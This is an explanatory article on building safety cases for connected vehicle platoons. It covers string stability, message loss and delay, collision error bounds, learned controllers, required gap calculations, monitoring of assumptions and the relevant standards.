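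A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other closely and coordinate by radio, which reduces air resistance and fits more traffic onto the road. It is a convenient example because the vehicles stay in one lane and keep their order, so most of the safety argument needs only distances along the road.

### String stability and collisions

Engineers often judge a platoon by its string stability. A platoon is string stable if a disturbance, such as a brief dip in speed, does not grow as it passes from the first vehicle to the last. Suppose the first of ten vehicles slows by 1 m/s. If each vehicle's dip is 10% larger than that of the vehicle ahead, the last one slows by 2.4 m/s. If each dip is 10% smaller, the last one slows by only 0.4 m/s. For vehicles that listen only to the one ahead, the usual test is

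|H(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency ω

where H(jω) is the ratio of a vehicle's oscillation to that of the vehicle in front.

This ratio doesn't depend on how far apart the vehicles are or how hard the first one brakes, so a string-stable platoon can still crash. Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulated ten vehicles at 30 m/s with gaps of 18.3 m. Each vehicle always has current values for its own gap and how fast the gap is changing. Ten times a second, it tries to send its intended acceleration to the vehicle behind, which keeps using the last value it received. The controller is a linear formula, not a neural network. Its two settings, k_p and k_d, determine how strongly it responds to gap errors and to their rate of change, respectively.

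For these vehicles, an earlier analysis gives k_d > 1.5 k_p as a condition for string stability. With k_p at 0.2, any k_d above 0.3 satisfies it. But when the front of the platoon braked and seven of every eight messages were lost, vehicles collided at every tested k_d up to 0.7. With k_p at 0.25, they collided when k_d was 0.95 or less, or 1.15 or more.

The earlier analysis still holds under its assumption of sufficiently frequent communication, but one message every 0.8 seconds is too infrequent to meet that assumption. A safety case that cites string stability therefore has to state how often messages must arrive.

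Braking in this scenario was gentle, at no more than 1.2 m/s². With independent losses of 80%, collisions became very likely once braking exceeded about 1.5 m/s². The main scenario also ends 20 seconds after braking begins, when the front of the platoon would still be moving at about 8 m/s, so it could miss a later collision.

Evidence from a single driving pattern is not enough to choose the settings, because settings that help in one situation can hurt in another. A smaller k_p generally left larger gaps under sudden braking, but a larger k_p did so when the front vehicle repeatedly sped up and slowed down and every second message was lost.

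#### A guaranteed error bound on the minimum distance

To rule out collisions between simulated moments, Chen and Cetinkaya calculate the state exactly at each moment and then limit how much any gap can change before the next. If s is the time since the last calculation, the change is at most

√2 (‖x‖ + ‖Bu‖/‖A‖)(e^(‖A‖s) − 1)

Here x contains the positions, speeds and other variables of all the vehicles, u contains the inputs, and A and B are the matrices of the linear model. The method picks s so that this limit never exceeds α, which is 1 m in the experiments. If the smallest calculated gap is more than 1 m, no collision occurred in the simulated period. If the gap is smaller, a collision can't be ruled out.

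The limit is very conservative. A simulation with equal steps would need 5-microsecond steps to guarantee the same accuracy, and a gap closing at 5 m/s shrinks by only 0.025 mm in that time. A second version of the method uses a tighter limit and needs about a hundredth as many steps. Even so, 20,000 simulations took around 30 hours on a laptop.

These simulations were needed because some failures were rare. With independent losses of 80% and one string-stable choice of settings, the smallest gap was typically more than 8 m, but a few of 10,000 runs ended in a collision. The error bound covers only the accuracy of the calculation, not whether the vehicle model is right or whether real losses follow the simulated pattern.

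### Evidence from learned controllers and hardware

*DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a platoon controller that changes which vehicles receive messages from which others. During training, the method estimates how much a vehicle's action would change if it took another vehicle's action into account. A small network learns from these estimates to select a limited number of senders.

To cope with delay, each vehicle's input includes its last action and the age of the latest message. Xu and colleagues argue that this restores the Markov property, but one stored action is enough only when the delay is one step, and the input leaves out messages still in transit.

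The simulated platoon had six vehicles. The first followed a recorded trajectory from congested traffic on a Californian motorway, and the other five used the learned controller. The stability index in the table combines errors in distance and speed, so lower is better. A higher comfort score means smoother acceleration.

| Controller | Stability index, first follower | Stability index, last follower | Comfort, last follower |
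|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimisation | 0.109 | 0.312 | 0.302 |
| Single-agent learning with changing links | 0.097 | 0.221 | 0.548 |
| Multi-agent learning with fixed links | 0.114 | 0.279 | 0.505 |
| Multi-agent learning, links chosen by relevance | 0.103 | 0.221 | 0.629 |
| DCT-MARL | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.775 |

From the first follower to the last, the index grew by about 20% with DCT-MARL and nearly tripled with conventional optimisation. This is good evidence that DCT-MARL reduces the growth of disturbances, but it does not prove string stability.

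The paper is weak evidence about collisions because it reports neither collisions nor minimum distances, and the vehicles could not brake harder than 3 m/s². It describes the radio in detail, with 190-byte messages every 100 milliseconds and a model of fading signals, but does not give the resulting delays or loss rates, so a reader can't tell whether the platoon ever experienced a long burst of lost messages.

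#### Four robots in a laboratory

*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous, 2025) tested a linear controller on a platoon of four wheeled robots with a top speed of about 1 m/s. The third and fourth robots each received messages from the two robots ahead. The robots followed each other stably, but their spacing errors differed from those in simulation. Possible reasons include sensor errors, uneven friction and radio delays.

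Dutta and colleagues measured a delay of 0.05 seconds and chose settings that satisfy sufficient conditions for string stability. Substituting these settings into the conditions shows that one condition fails once the delay exceeds about 0.07 seconds. The platoon might remain string stable at longer delays, but the proof would no longer apply.

This small margin matters because they also report that losses and delays increased when the platoon had more than three vehicles. They give no figures, so it is unclear whether the delay passed 0.07 seconds. The robots used TCP, a protocol that resends lost packets and holds back later ones until the missing packet arrives, so a loss reaches the controller as a delay. A safety case for a ten-vehicle platoon therefore needs delays measured in a platoon of that size.

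#### Small cars with a shield

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained three simulated cars and then ran the policy on cars one tenth of normal size. The policy chooses an action such as changing lane or braking. A barrier function then checks the distance to the vehicle directly ahead:

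h = gap − c v − d

Here v is the car's own speed, and c and d are constants. If no permitted control satisfies the barrier condition, the shield rejects the action.

The cars drove on a three-lane track and a two-lane oval with zero, one or two obstacles, and the collision counts were the same on both tracks. With the shield and messages, the cars had no collisions. Without the shield, they had one, two and three collisions as the number of obstacles rose from zero to two. With the shield but no messages, they had zero, one and one.

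The collisions that occurred without messages show that the shield's guarantee did not hold in every setting. This may be because the barrier covers only the vehicle ahead and not a car alongside during a lane change.

The paper does not give the number of runs behind each count. If each count comes from a single run, six runs without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of up to 39% per run, at 95% confidence. In simulation, the full system had no collisions in 50 episodes, which gives a bound of 5.8% per episode.

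Training used a fixed delay of one time step, and the shield checked the delayed state without subtracting the distance another car might have moved since then. The results therefore support combining a shield with messages, but they don't establish how much delay is safe.

### How much space the platoon needs

A safety case has to show that the gaps are large enough for the hardest braking it covers. Let v_f be the follower's speed and v_p the speed of the vehicle in front, and let b_f and b_p be their braking rates. If the follower's brakes act T seconds after those of the vehicle in front, the gap must be at least

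G = D + v_f T + v_f²/2b_f − v_p²/2b_p

where D is the distance that should remain when both have stopped. The formula applies when the follower is at least as fast as the vehicle in front and brakes no harder.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 m/s and D is 2 m. The follower can brake at 5 m/s² and the vehicle in front at 6 m/s². The difference in braking alone requires a gap of 10.4 m. As in the earlier examples, vehicles send ten messages a second, each message takes 0.04 seconds to arrive, and the follower needs 0.1 seconds to react. Its own forward sensor takes 0.5 seconds to confirm that the vehicle in front is braking.

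| How the follower learns of the braking | T | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Next message, with no losses | 0.24 s | 18.4 m |
| Its own sensor | 0.60 s | 27.4 m |
| First message after five losses | 0.74 s | 30.9 m |

With a gap of 18.4 m, losing the first message after braking starts uses up another 2.5 m, which is more than the 2 m reserve. At an average loss rate of 10%, this happens about once in every ten braking events, so a gap this small can support only a probabilistic claim.

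In the last two rows, allowing for five lost messages takes more space than following by sensor alone, so the radio does not let these vehicles drive closer together under a worst-case claim. It can still provide a second source of warning, so that with a gap of 31 m, a collision requires both the radio and the sensor to fail.

### The argument as a table

The overall claim is that any vehicle in a platoon of ten, travelling at up to 25 m/s on a dry motorway, can brake at up to 6 m/s² without being hit from behind. Each row of the table supports part of this claim.

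| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps are large enough when braking starts | String-stability analysis and tests of the whole platoon | Spacing errors stay as small as in the tests | Gap and both speeds |
| A delivered message arrives in time | Network logs | Delay bound: no message takes more than 0.04 s | Message age |
| The warning survives a loss burst | Logs of burst lengths and tests with injected bursts | Burst length: at most five losses in a row | Missing sequence numbers |
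| Each follower stops in the available space | Brake tests and the gap formula | Braking capacity: at least 5 m/s² behind, at most 6 m/s² in front | Estimated braking capacity of both vehicles |
| Vehicles can drive safely without radio | Sensor tests and a verified fallback | Sensor range of at least 67 m, with braking detected within 0.5 s | Distance at which the sensor detects known objects |
| The controllers interact as they did in the tests | Reachability analysis and test episodes | Software share: all ten vehicles run the tested version | Version number in each message |

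String stability belongs in the first row. It helps keep the tenth vehicle close to its intended gap before an emergency, but the evidence that this gap is sufficient has to come from other rows.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend giving each component a contract that states such assumptions, including latency bounds and sensor quality. When an assumption fails, the component should report a degraded or unknown status instead of passing on a value that looks normal. For a platoon, the safest rule is to treat "unknown" as a failure.

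**Spacing.** Each vehicle compares its measured gap with the gap the formula gives for both vehicles' current speeds. A fixed limit of 31 m would not be enough, because a follower travelling at 26 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s needs 5.8 m more. If the gap is too small, the follower slows gently until the gap is large enough.

**Delay bound.** The vehicle calculates the age of the latest message from the time when the message's measurements were taken. When the age exceeds 0.64 seconds, the vehicle switches to following by sensor alone, and its current gap is large enough for this. It does the same if its clock loses synchronisation, because it then cannot calculate the age. If the sensor has also failed, it brakes at once. The timeout can equal δ here because the gap already includes the 0.1-second reaction time.

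The vehicle can detect a long burst of lost messages from the message age while the burst is happening. It can then use sequence numbers to check whether such bursts are more frequent than the network logs suggested. If they are, the evidence no longer applies to this road or this radio, and the vehicle should keep to sensor-only following for the rest of the trip and report the data to the operator.

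**Braking capacity.** A vehicle can't measure its maximum braking without braking hard, but it can estimate it from its load, brake temperature and how much its wheels slip during light braking, then send the estimate to its neighbours. If a follower's capacity falls from 5 to 4 m/s² while the vehicle in front can still brake at 6 m/s², the required gap grows by 15.6 m, so the follower has to drop back or slow down. Putting the vehicles with the weakest brakes at the front reduces this problem.

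The first vehicle has to rely on its own sensor to detect obstacles because it receives no warning from anyone ahead. The same is true of a follower if the vehicle in front swerves around a stationary object. Stopping from 25 m/s with 2 m to spare takes 67 m. The vehicle can check its sensor's range using road signs whose positions it knows. If fog reduces the range to 40 m, the vehicle has to slow to 19 m/s and tell the others to do the same.

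If 95% of a fleet runs the tested software version, there is about a 60% chance that all ten vehicles in a randomly picked platoon run it. When version numbers do not match, the vehicle behind treats the one in front as unknown traffic and follows it using only its own sensor. It does the same when its sensor detects a vehicle that sends no messages, such as a car that has cut in. If all ten vehicles run the same version, one software fault can affect them all at once, so the fallback should not share code with the learned controller.

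### One radio failure can silence every link

The platoon has nine links, each from one vehicle to the next. In Chen and Cetinkaya's random-loss simulations, every link loses messages independently with the same probability. At a loss rate of 80%, the probability that all nine links lose the first seven messages after braking starts is 0.8⁶³, or about one in 1.3 million. A test of 10,000 runs would probably not include this case.

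Suppose instead that all the losses have one cause, such as a jammer or an overloaded channel, so every link fails at the same moments. The average loss on each link is still 80%, but the probability becomes 0.8⁷, or 21%. About one emergency stop in five would begin with 0.7 seconds of silence along the whole platoon. Measurements of each link on its own would look the same in both cases.

The same mistake can make backup links look better than they are. In some platoons, each vehicle listens to both the first vehicle and the one directly ahead. In the earlier burst model, a link was timed out about 4% of the time. If the two links fail independently, both are out 0.16% of the time, and about 1.6 of every 1,000 emergency stops would happen without a radio warning. If one fault disables both links, about 40 of every 1,000 would. Without evidence of independence, the only safe upper limit on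 the probability that both links fail is the smaller of the two individual failure probabilities, which here is 4%.

The logs can help settle the question if they record all links on a common clock. An engineer can then count how often several links fail together and replay those failures in tests. Chen and Cetinkaya's simulation accepts recorded loss sequences, and its model of consecutive losses already drops messages on every link at the same times.

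The forward sensor is a better backup than a second radio link because a jammer on the radio channel is unlikely to affect it. But a fault in a shared power supply, clock or computer could still disable both the sensor and the radio. The safety case should name every such shared part and describe what the vehicle does if that part fails.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The main documents for this kind of system come from aviation and road transport:

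| Document | Edition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | F3269-21, approved in July 2021 | Active industry standard |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Published industry standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Publicly available specification, an interim form of ISO document |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning | Issue 2, March 2024 | Guidance; proposed specifications went out for consultation in November 2025 |

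#### ASTM F3269

Run-time assurance covers methods such as shields and the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 case in which an F-16 pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

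ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out the required parts, mainly for unmanned aircraft. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for dangerous behaviour, a switch selects the active controller, and a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. The standard was still in ASTM's list for 2026.

Two of its requirements fit the platoon closely. Designers must quantify how timing and latency affect every component, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The input manager must also output the latency, update rate, accuracy and precision of its data. These requirements correspond to T in the gap formula and to the message age.

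ASTM wrote the standard for a single run-time assurance system, but allows several if they do not compete to control the same output. Ten vehicles meet this condition because each controls only its own brakes, yet one vehicle's recovery manoeuvre can still endanger the vehicle behind. The platoon as a whole therefore still needs its own safety argument. ASTM notes that when it wrote the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such complex functions.

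#### UL 4600

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the text of UL 4600, deals with safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers vehicles operating alone or as part of a team, and names a platoon as an example. It also covers the reliability of hardware and software needed for machine learning.

UL prescribes the topics a safety case must address and leaves the argument to the developer. A platoon developer therefore has to choose and defend the delay bound, the longest loss burst and the required gap. Two companies could both follow the standard and choose different values, which would cause trouble if their vehicles joined the same platoon.

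#### ISO/PAS 8800 and European aviation guidance

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses unsafe behaviour of a road vehicle caused by errors or limitations in its AI components, so it is useful for the data, training and testing behind each learned controller. But a collision can occur even when every controller acts reasonably on old information, so the developer still needs a separate argument about the messages and the platoon as a whole.

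EASA's concept paper covers applications that assist people or work with them under human oversight. By "human–AI teaming" it means cooperation between a person and a machine, not among machines. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, the usual way to train the controllers described here, to later work. A drone swarm that flies itself and is trained this way would therefore fall outside its scope for both reasons. Developers can still use the paper's approach to defining the operating conditions and checking that the training data cover them, including the message ages and bursts of message loss expected in flight.
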